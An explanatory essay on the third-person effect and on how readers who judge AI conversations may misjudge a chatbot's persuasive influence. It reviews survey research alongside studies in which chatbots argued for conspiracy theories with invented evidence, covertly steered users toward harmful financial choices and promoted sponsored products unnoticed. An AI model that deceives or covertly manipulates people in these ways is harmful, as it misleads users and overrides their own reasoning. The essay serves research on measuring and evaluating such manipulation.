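# The third-person effect and outside judgments of AI persuasion

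## What the third-person effect is and why it matters for judging AI persuasion

The third-person effect is the hypothesis, from communication research, that people expect a persuasive message to sway others more than it sways them, and that this expectation may lead them to act, for instance by supporting censorship. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison proposed it in 1983, when the messages in question came from newspapers, television and propaganda leaflets. It also matters for AI research, because researchers often ask an outsider, either a person or another AI model, to read a conversation and judge whether a chatbot manipulated someone. An outsider who thinks other people are easily led may overestimate the chatbot's influence.

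A real conversation illustrates the difficulty. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot. One participant chose the claim that the government spreads "chemtrails" (chemicals supposedly released from aircraft) to control behaviour, and rated it 49 on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue for the claim, did so with invented evidence. Afterwards the participant rated the claim 99. A second conversation, in which the AI corrected the falsehoods, lowered the rating to 10.

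Straight after the first conversation, the participant might say that the arguments were good. This would not be unusual. In the first of the four experiments, participants rated the chatbot's arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength when it argued for a conspiracy, and 3.84 when it argued against one. An outside reader of the transcript might instead say that the chatbot manipulated a gullible person. Here the reader would have a clear advantage, because the evidence was fake and a reader has time to check it. If the evidence had been real but one-sided, it would be much harder to say whose account to prefer.

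### Davison's hypothesis

Davison traced the idea to a story he came across in 1949 or 1950. During the battle of Iwo Jima, the Japanese aimed propaganda leaflets at Black American soldiers, telling them that Japan had no quarrel with them and that they should surrender or desert. There was no sign that the leaflets affected the soldiers, but the next day American commanders withdrew the unit, and a reshuffle of officers followed. If the leaflets had any effect, it came through officers who worried about how the soldiers would react.

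Some years later Davison interviewed West German journalists about the influence of the press on foreign policy. They often answered that editorials had little effect on people like themselves and Davison, but that "the ordinary reader is likely to be influenced quite a lot". Davison could find no evidence for this claim.

In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), Davison turned such observations into a hypothesis with two parts. The perceptual part is that people exposed to a persuasive message will expect it to affect others more than themselves. The behavioural part is that this expectation may lead them to act. A message can therefore have consequences without persuading anybody, because people act on the reaction they expect from others. Davison thought this might help explain why religious leaders fear heretical propaganda and political rulers fear dissent. He also connected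 it with censorship, saying that censors never admit the material influenced them, only that it will influence more impressionable people.

His evidence was thin. He ran four informal surveys of 25 to 35 people each, on election campaigns, early presidential primaries and television advertising to children, and each time respondents thought others were affected more than they were themselves. He also used two American opinion surveys from 1945, quoted in Monck's *The Third Person Effect* (2007). Nearly four in five respondents said the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitude to Jews in the United States, but in one of the surveys over half expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse.

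Those figures contradict each other less than they seem to. Roughly a fifth of respondents did not answer "no change", so anyone who expected some other people to shift may well have been right. The "no change" answers were also self-reports, and nobody measured respondents' attitudes before and after the news. Davison himself asked whether people overestimate effects on others or underestimate effects on themselves, and some later studies support the second possibility.

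Perloff and Shen (2023) review the large body of research that followed Davison's work in *The Third-Person Effect 40 Years After Davison Penned It*. The perceptual part has held up well, with pooled studies showing a fairly large gap between people's estimates of influence on others and on themselves. The behavioural part has weaker support, as several contributors argue in *Another Point of View* (Schmierbach, Andsager and colleagues, 2023), a set of replies to that review. Benjamin Lyons and Ye Sun describe Davison's version of it as a vague conjecture based on anecdotes. Mike Schmierbach points to a measurement problem. Researchers usually subtract a person's estimate of influence on themselves from their estimate of influence on others, then show that the difference correlates with support for restrictions. But the estimate for others could produce that correlation by itself, because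 someone who believes a message powerfully affects the public may want to restrict it whatever they think it does to them.

Zhongdang Pan, another contributor, thinks the field drifted away from Davison's main interest in what people do when they fear a message's effects. That interest is relevant again in evaluating AI, because a panel that overrates a chatbot's influence on its users might recommend restrictions that the facts do not support, somewhat as the commanders on Iwo Jima withdrew soldiers who had shown no sign of deserting.

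### Why evaluators ask readers at all

The obvious alternative is to ask the participants, but they often fail to notice what a chatbot is trying to do. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them toward a harmful aim, such as taking high risks with their money. About half saw on-screen warnings about its tactics. The 250 who saw none moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the belief the chatbot was pushing, yet they rated their trust in its good intentions at 5.02 out of 7. They had some suspicion, since they rated its advice 4.30 out of 7 for bias, slightly above the midpoint. Their opinion of the advice fell once the researchers revealed the hidden aim, although the conversation had not changed.

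Other experiments had similar results. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted sponsored products to shoppers. Only 22.3% of participants reported noticing any bias, and 14.6% did when the promotion was subtler. In the financial scenarios of *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 86.8% of participants found one manipulative agent helpful and 78.9% found another helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral agent. Without being asked, 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the first manipulative agent and 28.9% did in the second.

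These results are a little less worrying than they seem, because most of the questions were about the chatbot rather than its influence. A person can find a chatbot helpful and well-meaning and also say, correctly, that it changed their mind. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked about the two separately. They had 240 people rank three comparable stocks, discuss them with an AI that favoured a particular ranking, and rank them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to a participant's circumstances and values, the share who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Those participants also reported feeling more influenced, but their opinion of the AI, including how correct or trustworthy they thought it was, did not detectably change. So participants can sometimes tell that they were influenced, and we shouldn't treat low suspicion of a chatbot as a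 report of no influence.

Outside experiments, researchers may be unable to question the people whose conversations they study. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They mostly rated the potential for such harm, because it is often unclear from a transcript what a user values or did afterwards. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those flagged as moderate or severe received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. If the flags are right, user approval is a bad guide to this kind of harm. But the flags are also a reader's judgment, and we can't tell from the approval ratings whether the reader or the users judged better.

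### Four quantities

Disputes about who is right here easily run together four different things:

| Quantity | How a researcher obtains it |
| --- | --- |
| Reported influence | The participant says how much the conversation changed their view |
| Attributed influence | The reader says how much it changed the participant's view |
| Reader's self-estimate | The reader says how much the same conversation would have changed the reader's own view |
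| Measured influence | The researcher compares people who had the conversation with a control group and takes the average difference |

The classic third-person finding is a self–other gap, which is a person's estimate of a message's influence on others minus their estimate of its influence on themselves. For a reader, this is attributed influence minus the reader's self-estimate. An evaluation that collects only attributed influence cannot reveal this gap.

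The gap also doesn't show which estimate is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers think a set of conversations moved participants by 12 points on average and would have moved the readers themselves by 4, a gap of 8 points. If a control group shows that the true average is 12, the readers judged the participants correctly, and any mistake is in their estimate for themselves. If the true average is 4, they overestimated the effect on the participants.

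A disagreement between reader and participant does not by itself establish a third-person effect, because it compares the judgments of two people rather than two judgments by one person. The chemtrails reader might report more influence than the participant does because the reader exaggerates, or because the participant missed something.

### What nobody can observe about one person

Measured influence is the only one of the four that does not depend on somebody's impression of how influence works, and it exists only as an average. The effect of a conversation on one person is the difference between what that person believes afterwards and what the same person would have believed at that moment without it. Only one of these ever happens. The before–after change therefore mixes two things:

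*before–after change = effect of the conversation + change that would have happened anyway*

The chemtrails participant's rating rose by 50 points. This person might have moved the slider from 49 to 60 without a chatbot, just by spending a few minutes describing the theory and thinking about it. The conversation's effect would then be 39 points. Nobody can check this, even by repeating the test later, because the participant has already had the conversation.

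Random assignment gets around this for groups. If chance decides who talks to the chatbot, the two groups should on average have drifted equally, and the remaining difference comes from the conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used this method with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. The control group read information cards that also leaned to one side. The study therefore measured how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading material, and a control group that read nothing might have given a different figure. Measured influence always depends on such a comparison, which matters when a researcher tells readers what to estimate.

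Other studies lack such a group. Costello and colleagues left it out because earlier work with the same method found essentially no belief change in people who talked to an AI about something unrelated. That is a fair reason to trust their averages, but a single participant's beliefs could still drift a lot in either direction even if drift averages out to zero. Smith and colleagues did have a control group, whose members talked to the same manipulative chatbot without the warnings. Comparing the groups shows that the warnings cut the average movement from 15.3 points to 3.3, but the 15.3 itself is only a before-after change. Individual changes in the unwarned group also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Some of that variation must be real differences in how far people were moved, and some must be noise in how people use a slider, but the data cannot separate the two.

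This limits how researchers can score readers' estimates. They can check whether the estimates match measured influence on average, or whether readers correctly identify which kinds of conversation have more influence. For a single transcript, they can compare the estimate only with the before–after change. In the invented version of the chemtrails case, a reader who estimated 39 points would be exactly right but would be scored as 11 points too low.

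### Size and legitimacy

Akbulut and colleagues build their evaluation around the difference between how far a belief moved and whether it moved in an acceptable way. They treat manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. They consider this a harm in the process, whether or not it works. Harm in the outcome depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the change is bad for the person. They measured process harm by counting manipulative cues in the model's writing, and used changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how likely the manipulation was to succeed.

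Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *The Hidden Puppet Master* after collecting 1,035 advice conversations. They concluded that manipulative language can fail to change a belief, while subtle steering can change one substantially without being caught by existing detection methods. They also divided legitimacy into two questions, whether something is manipulation and whether it is wrong. A chatbot that covertly steers a user toward something good for them could count as manipulative without clearly being wrong.

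The conspiracy experiments show that the size of a chatbot's effect on belief is a poor guide to whether its influence is legitimate. In the first, chatbots arguing for a conspiracy raised belief by 13.6 points and those arguing against lowered it by 12.1, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Someone who judged only by how far beliefs moved would have to treat the two alike. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments. Just 5.9% of its claims in favour of conspiracies were then plainly false, but belief still rose by 4.55 points. The researchers suggest that the AI misled people with selected true statements. This effect was smaller, and a reader who checked every fact could easily judge the influence legitimate.

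A reader can therefore be right about whether the persuasion was legitimate and wrong about how large its effect was, or the reverse. Someone who spots the fake evidence in the chemtrails conversation, but guesses that it moved the participant by 10 points, has judged the legitimacy correctly and probably got the size badly wrong. Someone who guesses 50 and believes the evidence has made the opposite mistake. Davison's hypothesis is about size, so it affects a verdict of manipulation only if readers infer manipulation from size, for instance by assuming that a person who changed their mind so much must have been tricked.

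The third-person effect was found in surveys about "other people", and it may not apply to readers of a particular person's conversation. Davison's respondents were thinking about voters, newspaper audiences and other people's children, none of whom were there to speak for themselves. A reader of a transcript can see one person's own words, including their doubts and objections. Some readers are also AI models, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to estimate influence on itself.

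## How large the gap is and what changes it

Researchers usually measure the self–other gap by asking one question about the respondent and one about other people. In *How Perceived Persuasive Intent and Reactance Contribute to Third-Person Perceptions*, for example, Scherr and Müller had people in Germany read an interview that seemed to come from a news magazine. They then asked how much the arguments influenced the reader's own judgment and how much they influenced the general population's, each from 1 (no influence) to 7 (very strong influence). For each person, they subtracted the first rating from the second.

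Someone who answers 2 for themselves and 5 for the general population has a gap of 3. Someone who answers 5 for themselves and 4 for the general population has a gap of −1, which counts toward a first-person effect. The researcher then averages everyone's gaps.

Average gaps are often well below 3. Zhang (2023), in *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others*, asked 727 American adults how likely beer commercials were to make them, and most other Americans, binge-drink. The averages were 2.50 for themselves and 3.32 for others out of 7, a gap of 0.82. Both are on the "unlikely" side of the midpoint, so on average respondents thought the commercials were rather unlikely to have this effect on other people and a bit less likely to have it on themselves. The gaps for pornography and graphic violence were almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.79.

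The usual scale also doesn't record the direction of an effect. In *Another Point of View*, Patrick Meirick used scales that let people report an effect opposite to the one the message intended. People who saw an advert from an opposing candidate said, on average, that it made them like the candidate less. On the usual scale, which runs from "no influence" to "very strong influence", they would have had to deny the effect or report it in a way that looks like persuasion.

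### Pooled estimates

Two meta-analyses estimate the typical size of the gap. McLeod, Wise and Perryman (2017) cite both in their review of the field, *Thinking about the media*. Paul, Salwen and Dupagne (2000) combined 121 effects from 32 studies and found r = .50. Sun, Pan and Shen (2008), in *Understanding the third-person perception*, combined 372 effects from 106 studies in 60 papers. Scherr and Müller report their pooled figure as r = .31.

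Here r is the correlation between whom the question is about (oneself or others) and the number the respondent gives. An r of .31 means that whom the question is about accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the answers (.31 squared is about .10). It corresponds to a d of about .65, where d is the difference between the two average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. The answers in Zhang's survey had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so a d of .65 would be a gap of about 1.2 points. If the answers follow bell curves, a randomly chosen answer about others will be higher than a randomly chosen answer about the self about 68% of the time. For r = .50, the gap would be about 2 points and the chance about 79%.

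These conversions are rough, because researchers can divide by different spreads. Zhang reports d = .64 for a gap of 0.82 points on beer commercials, using the spread of the individual gaps. Dividing by the spread of the answers, which is wider, would give about .46. So I wouldn't read much into small differences between published effect sizes.

It is not clear why the later estimate is so much lower. Paul and colleagues found larger gaps among college students and in non-random samples. They suggested that students might think themselves smarter than other people, or that relying on student samples had distorted the results. But Sun and colleagues found that the gap did not depend on research procedures. The mix of messages may also have changed between the two reviews. Both reviews found the gap in the same direction. Sun and colleagues also looked for signs that journals had favoured positive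 results, and tallied another 124 self–other comparisons from studies that lacked the statistics needed for pooling.

### Desirability

Sun and colleagues found that the gap changes with how desirable it is to be influenced, how vulnerable the other people seem, how similar they are to the respondent, and how likely they are to see the message. McLeod and colleagues think desirability probably matters most, although in 2000 Paul and colleagues had found no reliable difference by desirability.

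Scherr and Müller's experiments illustrate how much a message's desirability can change the gap. In the first, 818 people read one of two versions of an interview about asylum policy, which framed similar arguments for or against accepting refugees. Asked whether people should be guided by the arguments, participants gave one version an average of 1.84 out of 7 and the other 4.23. The gap was 2.61 points among readers of the less desirable version and −0.40 among readers of the more desirable one. In the second experiment, on the supposed health benefits of tanning before sunbathing, the corresponding gaps were 2.21 and −0.75.

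Some of this gap may be accurate. An argument that people think nobody should follow probably did not persuade them, and they may be right that it would persuade some of the public. The gap reversed slightly for an interview that people rated only a little above the midpoint for desirability, whereas Scherr and Müller cite earlier work in which only the most desirable message removed the usual gap.

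The pooled evidence for desirable messages is less clear. Sun and colleagues found an average of d = −.17, a small first-person effect, but later researchers disagree about whether it differs reliably from zero. Scherr and Müller give its 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) as −.34 to −.01. Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*, say that the interval includes zero. A single minus sign may explain the disagreement, since an interval from −.34 to .01 would include zero and have nearly the same midpoint.

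Moser and colleagues suspected that "influence" meant different things for different messages. A listener might agree with rap lyrics that condemn violence but dislike rap, and so report little influence. They therefore reanalysed only the advertising studies, because advertising is plainly meant to persuade. They also corrected three effects that had the wrong sign in the original database.

| Being influenced seems | Sun and colleagues, all kinds of message | Moser and colleagues, advertising only |
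| --- | --- | --- |
| Undesirable | d = .86 | d = .83 (27 effects) |
| Ambiguous | d = .65 | d = .53 (5 effects) |
| Desirable | d = −.17 | d = −.47 (7 effects) |

The first-person effect in the last row is fairly large, but it comes from only 736 people. Moser and colleagues therefore turned to a second meta-analysis, by Martin Eisend, which pooled studies of public service announcements (adverts for causes such as road safety) and reported an average of −.09. They read each study, excluded some as unsuitable, and got an average of −.16 from 33 effects, with an interval from −.27 to −.04. This first-person effect is very small. Under the same assumptions as before, a random answer about oneself would be higher than a random answer about others only about 55% of the time.

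The figure also depends on which studies Moser and colleagues excluded, and they made those choices while expecting a first-person effect. Some of their reasons are good. In one case, people who admitted that a message had changed them would also have been admitting to past bad behaviour. But they kept other studies they doubted, and another team could reasonably have chosen differently. I think the safest reading is that desirability removes most of the usual gap and sometimes reverses it.

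Studies of desirable messages have found gaps in both directions. According to McLeod and colleagues' review, hospital workers thought posters about hand-washing influenced others more than themselves, while viewers of the climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* thought it had influenced them more than others. Perhaps the hospital workers felt that they already washed their hands. In another experiment in the review, a health message with weak arguments produced the usual gap, and one with strong arguments reversed it. People who think an argument is good may be fairly willing to say it influenced them, which might matter for chatbots like the one in the conspiracy experiments, whose arguments participants rated highly.

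Whether a message is desirable also depends on who is judging, as Moser and colleagues point out with political advertising. In Meirick's research, the gap was larger for the opposing candidate's advert than for the favoured candidate's, even though participants thought the favoured candidate's advert influenced the public more. The larger gap must therefore have come from how little participants thought the opponent's advert influenced them. Someone who saw only the gaps could easily have concluded that people feared the opponent's advert more.

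### Who the others are

People expect more influence on groups that seem less able to resist. McLeod and colleagues review research in which respondents expected violent and misogynistic music lyrics to have stronger effects on younger people and people with less education. But people expect less influence on a group they believe knows the subject.

The gap also tends to grow as the others become more remote, which communication researchers call the social distance corollary. Cohen, Mutz and colleagues (1988) found that Stanford students expected other Stanford students to be influenced more than themselves, and other Californians more still. In later research, parents thought that a television serial affected other people's children more than their own.

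In one experiment in McLeod and colleagues' review, researchers changed participants' sense of distance directly by randomly assigning them to list either similarities or differences between themselves and the average person. Listing similarities reduced the gap, and listing differences increased it. The random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of Stanford students with Californians, because those groups differ in many ways besides distance.

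Exposure may also explain the gap, because a remote group may be more likely to come across the message. In the research on music lyrics, respondents' guesses about how much each group listened to such music explained their estimates better than perceived social differences did, and several later studies found the same. Another study in the review suggests that the two factors might combine, since distance increased the estimates only when the group seemed a plausible audience. For example, a teenager may see a retired judge as very different but probably won't worry about how death metal affects the judge, who seems unlikely to listen to it.

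People seem to use exposure differently when they judge effects on themselves than when they judge effects on others. In *Behind the third-person effect*, McLeod, Detenber and Eveland found that estimates for others roughly followed a rule that more exposure means more effect, while estimates for oneself followed a more complicated pattern that depended on other conditions.

Some self–other gaps may also be correct. A person who never watches a channel is right to say that it influences its viewers more. In *Not All Perceptual Gaps Were Created Equal*, Shen, Sun and Pan propose reserving the term "third-person perception" for exaggerated gaps and excluding those that rest on reasonably accurate information about exposure and vulnerability. This is sensible in principle, but researchers cannot tell the two kinds apart using the standard pair of questions.

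Seeing how other people reacted can also shrink the gap. McLeod and colleagues describe an experiment in which readers' comments below an online news story reduced the gap, perhaps because they reminded people that audiences do not passively absorb what they read. If so, surveys may find large gaps partly because respondents know little about the "general population" they are judging.

### One question or two

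A sceptic could say that the questions themselves create the gap. Someone who has just answered "how much does this influence you?" may read "how much does this influence others?" as an invitation to compare, and few people would choose to rate themselves as more gullible than others.

Price and Tewksbury (1996), in *Measuring the 3rd-Person Effect of News*, tested whether the gap arises because people compare themselves with others when they answer both questions. They ran two experiments with 287 people, using news stories that included President Clinton's possible role in the Whitewater financial scandal and the murder trial of O. J. Simpson. Some participants answered only the question about themselves, some only the question about others, and some both. If comparison creates the gap, it should disappear when the two questions go to different people.

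The experiments show that the gap can appear even when people aren't asked to compare themselves with others. People who answered only about others still gave higher numbers than people who answered only about themselves. Neither group's average differed significantly from the average for the same question among people who answered both. Participants were assigned at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from one group being more impressionable. But the experiments had fewer than 300 people spread over several conditions, so they could have missed a modest effect of asking both questions.

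The order of the questions made no overall difference either, but its effect depended on political knowledge. When the question about others came first, people who knew more about politics reported less influence on themselves. This happened again in the second experiment for two of three stories. Thinking about the public first may have made knowledgeable people feel more different from it. A researcher questioning a panel of experts might therefore want to ask them about themselves first, or vary the order.

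In one experiment that McLeod and colleagues review, the gap persisted even after researchers told participants that it was self-serving. But another study in the review found the third-person effect less prominent in real life than in surveys and controlled experiments. McLeod and colleagues also warn that people may not think about influence on others until a researcher brings it up.

### The trouble with subtraction

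Subtracting people's ratings of the effect on themselves from their ratings of the effect on others works well enough when a researcher only wants to know whether people rate others higher on average. It causes problems when the researcher uses each person's gap to predict something else, such as support for censorship. In *Do Difference Scores Make a Difference on the Third-person Effect?* (2017), Guangchao Feng notes that 57 of 73 published articles had used the subtracted score.

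The same gap can describe very different opinions. A person who answers 1 for self and 3 for others has a gap of 2, and so does a person who answers 5 and 7. The first thinks the message is nearly harmless and the second thinks it is very powerful, but both get the same score after subtraction.

Schmierbach's objection, that the estimate for others may account for all of the gap's correlations, is easiest to see in an extreme case. Suppose that everyone in a survey answers 1 for themselves. The gap is then the estimate for others minus 1, so anything that correlates with the gap correlates equally with the estimate for others. The researcher would seem to have found an effect of feeling less vulnerable than other people, even though respondents did not differ in how vulnerable they felt.

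The algebra shows what the subtraction assumes in general. A researcher who predicts support for censorship from the gap uses the equation

*support = a + b × (others − self)*

which is the same as

*support = a + b × others − b × self*

Using the gap alone to predict an outcome assumes that the two estimates, of influence on oneself and on others, have equal and opposite effects. That might be true, but it needs to be tested. The assumption was badly wrong in Feng's worked example, based on a real third-person study, where the two estimates entered separately explained 60.2% of the variation in the outcome and the gap alone explained 7.8%.

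Some researchers try to avoid this problem with the "diamond model", which uses both the difference between the two estimates and their sum. But both estimates can be calculated from the sum and the difference, so the model contains the same information. In Feng's example it explained the same 60.2%. Feng recommends a more flexible regression that adds the squares of the estimates and their product. None of those five predictors was statistically significant in the example, but the analysis may have been unable to separate the effects of so many overlapping terms.

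Subtraction can also produce very noisy scores. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between people that reflects real differences, as opposed to chance. If the two estimates have equal spread and equal reliability,

*reliability of the gap = (reliability of each estimate − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)*

In Zhang's survey, the estimates of harm to oneself and to others from beer commercials correlated at .74. Zhang measured each estimate with a single question, so their reliability is unknown. If it was a respectable .80, the reliability of the gap between them would be (.80 − .74) / (1 − .74), or about .23, and more than three quarters of the variation in people's gaps would be noise.

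Noise of this kind mostly cancels out in an average over hundreds of people, so the average gap can be reliable even though one person's gap provides very little information. An evaluator could reasonably use the average gap to describe a large panel of readers, but using one reader's gap to correct that reader's verdict would be much riskier.

### Support for restrictions

These problems matter most for the behavioural component of Davison's hypothesis. Researchers have linked the gap to support for censoring pornography, television violence, gambling adverts and violent video games. But McLeod and colleagues also list studies that found no such link, including one on films with gay characters in Singapore and one on regulating Facebook.

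Where the gap is linked to what people support or do, the link is weak. Lyons and Sun, in their contribution to *Another Point of View*, cite pooled correlations between .11 and .15, depending on the behaviour, which means the gap accounts for about 1% to 2% of the variation.

Attitudes to censorship may be linked to how much people think a message affects others, rather than to the gap between that estimate and their estimate for themselves. Chung and Moon (2016), in *Is the Third-Person Effect Real?*, reanalysed 13 earlier studies with 6,414 participants, along with data from another 692 people, and found that the estimate for others predicted these attitudes better than the gap did.

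Zhang's survey found no sign that the gap itself affects support for restrictions. If it did, then among people who see the same danger to others, those who consider themselves immune should be keener on restrictions. Each additional point of perceived harm to others went with 0.11 to 0.30 points more support for censorship, depending on the content. Each additional point of perceived harm to oneself went with 0.03 to 0.09 points more support, where the hypothesis predicts less, but these increases were not reliably different from zero.

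In Zhang's survey, the best predictor of support for censorship by far was how much the content offended the respondent personally. Each additional point of offense went with 0.51 to 0.67 points more support. Much of this support may therefore come from respondents' own disgust and have little to do with protecting impressionable people, though they may worry about other viewers as well.

Fear for others may still lead to action only among people who feel safe themselves. Schmierbach discusses this possibility in *Another Point of View* and recommends testing whether the two estimates interact. Zhang ran nine tests for such an interaction and found none.

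Even a reliable correlation with the gap would not show what causes what. Schmierbach suggests that some people may generally think themselves better than average and also like telling others what to watch, so the same trait would explain both their gap and their support for censorship. Or remembering vivid stories about media influence, such as news reports that blame a shooting on video games, may both widen the gap and make restrictions seem necessary. Lyons and Sun suggest that political interest could similarly increase both the gap and the urge to correct what others say. They add that the causation might run the other way, since someone who already wants to ban pornography has a motive to believe that it corrupts other people.

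The outcomes are often hypothetical too. Julie Andsager, another contributor, notes that early studies often asked whether respondents would contact a politician to call for restrictions. She suspects that many of the positive results came from respondents giving answers that sounded good, or from earlier questions that had prompted them. Social media may allow better tests, because people there can actually post a warning or decline to share something.

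A convincing test would change the gap by experiment and measure whether support for restrictions changed with it. Asking people to list their similarities to the average person would be one way to shrink the gap. But this could work by lowering their estimate of the effect on others, and then any change in support could be due to either the gap or that estimate. A better test would change only what people believe about themselves, for instance by showing them how far a message had moved their own ratings. If the gap drives support for restrictions, people who learn that they were susceptible should reduce their support, but if fear for others drives it, their support should stay the same or even rise.

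## Why people think others are more easily swayed

Researchers have not agreed on why people think others are more easily swayed than themselves. McLeod and colleagues suspect several causes, whose relative importance varies with conditions. The cause affects how far this research applies to AI conversations. If people rate others as more easily swayed in order to look good themselves, someone who reads a stranger's conversation and judges only the stranger may have little reason to exaggerate the AI's influence. But that reader could exaggerate it a lot if people simply assume that persuasive messages work on others.

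### Self-enhancement

The most common explanation is that being influenced seems like a weakness, so people deny that it happens to them. The more foolish or bad it would seem to fall for a message, the lower they rate their own susceptibility. They may also rate other people's susceptibility higher, which makes them look better by comparison.

A wish to look good would explain why the gap shrinks or reverses when being influenced seems good. It also fits a study in McLeod and colleagues' review, in which people thought harmful messages affected outsiders more than their own group, and beneficial messages affected their own group more. But the same people said that even the beneficial messages affected them personally less than others, which is odd if they wanted to look good.

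If people see others as more easily influenced because it protects their own self-image, they should do so less once they have another way to feel good about themselves. Several researchers tested this, but most did not find the effect. Tal-Or and Tsfati (2007) refined the test in *On the Substitutability of the Third-Person Perception* by looking within one area of a person's self-image at a time. They also tested the reverse, whether saying that others are more influenced reduces the need to protect one's self-image in other ways. They found that seeing others as more influenced and other forms of self-protection could partly replace each other, but only within the same area. Self-protection therefore seems to play some part, but the earlier failures make it unlikely to be the only cause.

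If vanity only lowers people's estimates of how much they themselves are influenced, it should not bias a reader's estimate for a stranger in a transcript. If it also raises estimates for others, the bias depends on the reader thinking "I wouldn't have fallen for that", a comparison an evaluator may never ask for. Price and Tewksbury found that estimates for others were about the same whether or not people also rated themselves. Their participants may have made the comparison unprompted, but a simpler reading is that estimates for others don't depend on it.

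### The bias blind spot

People can also miss influence on themselves even when they have no wish to look good. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that people check themselves for bias by searching their own thoughts. Most biasing processes are unconscious, so people find only the reasons for their judgment and conclude that they were objective. They can't search anyone else's thoughts, so they judge others by general theories about what sways people and by circumstantial evidence, such as whether a conclusion suits the person who reached it. If that person says they looked for bias and found none, people give the report much less weight than they give their own introspection.

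Pronin (2008), in *How We See Ourselves and How We See Others*, describes a study that shows how such a search can miss influence. Californians decided how they would vote on supposed ballot initiatives, and tended to copy their party's positions. Observers noticed this, but the voters themselves didn't. The party's position had changed what the initiatives seemed to be about. For example, a labour initiative looked friendlier to workers when voters knew that Democrats supported it. A voter could then sincerely say they supported it because it helped workers. A chatbot might influence someone in much the same way, and that person would remember only that they had good reasons.

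The best-known evidence comes from *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), which named the phenomenon. In its first survey, 24 Stanford students read neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances. They rated, from 1 to 9, how strongly they and the average American showed each one. Their average rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

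Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American, so in a second survey 30 students compared themselves with their classmates. They rated themselves 5.05 and the average classmate 5.85, a smaller but still reliable gap. The researchers also asked about three weaknesses that are hard to miss in oneself, at least afterwards: procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, 5.68 against 5.05, though the difference could be due to chance. So people don't claim to be better than others at everything, and they may be more willing to admit the weaknesses they can see.

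A third survey tested whether people see themselves as less biased than others because they don't notice their own biases or because they are ashamed of them. Six raters judged how aware people become of showing each of 16 biases and how badly each one reflects on a person. Then 76 travellers at San Francisco airport compared their own susceptibility with that of the average traveller there, each rating about half of the biases. The travellers rated themselves about half a point less susceptible than average, on a 9-point scale, to biases that people rarely notice, and about equally susceptible to the more noticeable ones. But most of the less noticeable biases were also the embarrassing ones, and sorting the biases by embarrassment gave much the same result. Pronin and colleagues concluded that they could not separate the two causes, and that each probably reinforces the other.

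If anything, the correlations from this survey favour self-enhancement. Across the 16 biases, travellers' claims to be less susceptible correlated at .70 with how badly a bias reflects on people and at .42 with how hard it is to notice. Those two ratings correlated at .49 with each other. Holding the other rating constant, using the standard partial correlation formula, reduces the first correlation to about .62 and the second to only .12. With just 16 biases these figures are very imprecise, but they give little reason to think that how hard a bias is to notice matters more than how badly it reflects on people.

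Pronin and colleagues also tested whether people would admit to a bias they had just shown. They had 91 students compare themselves with the average Stanford student on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70–80% of people do this, and judged how accurate their own ratings were. Of the 79, only 24% thought they had rated themselves too highly, while 63% thought their ratings were accurate and 13% thought them too modest. The researchers assumed that about half of the 91 students could be better than average. If so, at least 14 of the 60 who thought their ratings accurate or too modest were wrong. However, vanity could explain this as easily as faith in introspection.

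Their last study is closer to reading a transcript, because people judged a particular person whose answers they could see. Twenty pairs of students took a sham test of social intelligence, and one member of each pair was randomly given a high score and the other a low score. In 15 pairs, the high scorer rated the test as more valid than the low scorer did, with averages of 4.53 and 2.13 out of 7. Everyone read about this kind of bias, saw both scores and both ratings, and judged how much each person's score had influenced their rating of the test. In those 15 pairs, students rated the influence at 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves. A second question, about "self-protective" tendencies, produced a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

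Nearly all of the gap came from the high scorers, who rated the influence at 5.00 for their partners and 3.67 for themselves. Low scorers saw little difference, at 3.60 and 3.40. The high scorers may have been partly right, since the low scorers' opinions of the test were more extreme. Because these partners had always disagreed, we can't tell from the study whether people see bias in everyone else or mainly in those who disagree with them. Pronin and colleagues expect disagreement to matter a great deal, because people tend to think they see an issue as it really is and look for bias in anyone who sees it differently.

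Conformity is closer to persuasion than most of these biases are. In *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep*, Pronin, Berger and Molouki (2007) ran five studies on subjects from shopping to politics and found that people thought they conformed less than others did. They concluded that the wish to look good was not enough to explain this, and that people's attention to their own introspections also contributed. But Plowman (2025) points out in *Do People Really Think They Are Alone In A Crowd Of Sheep?* that one of the studies had only 40 participants, all from Princeton.

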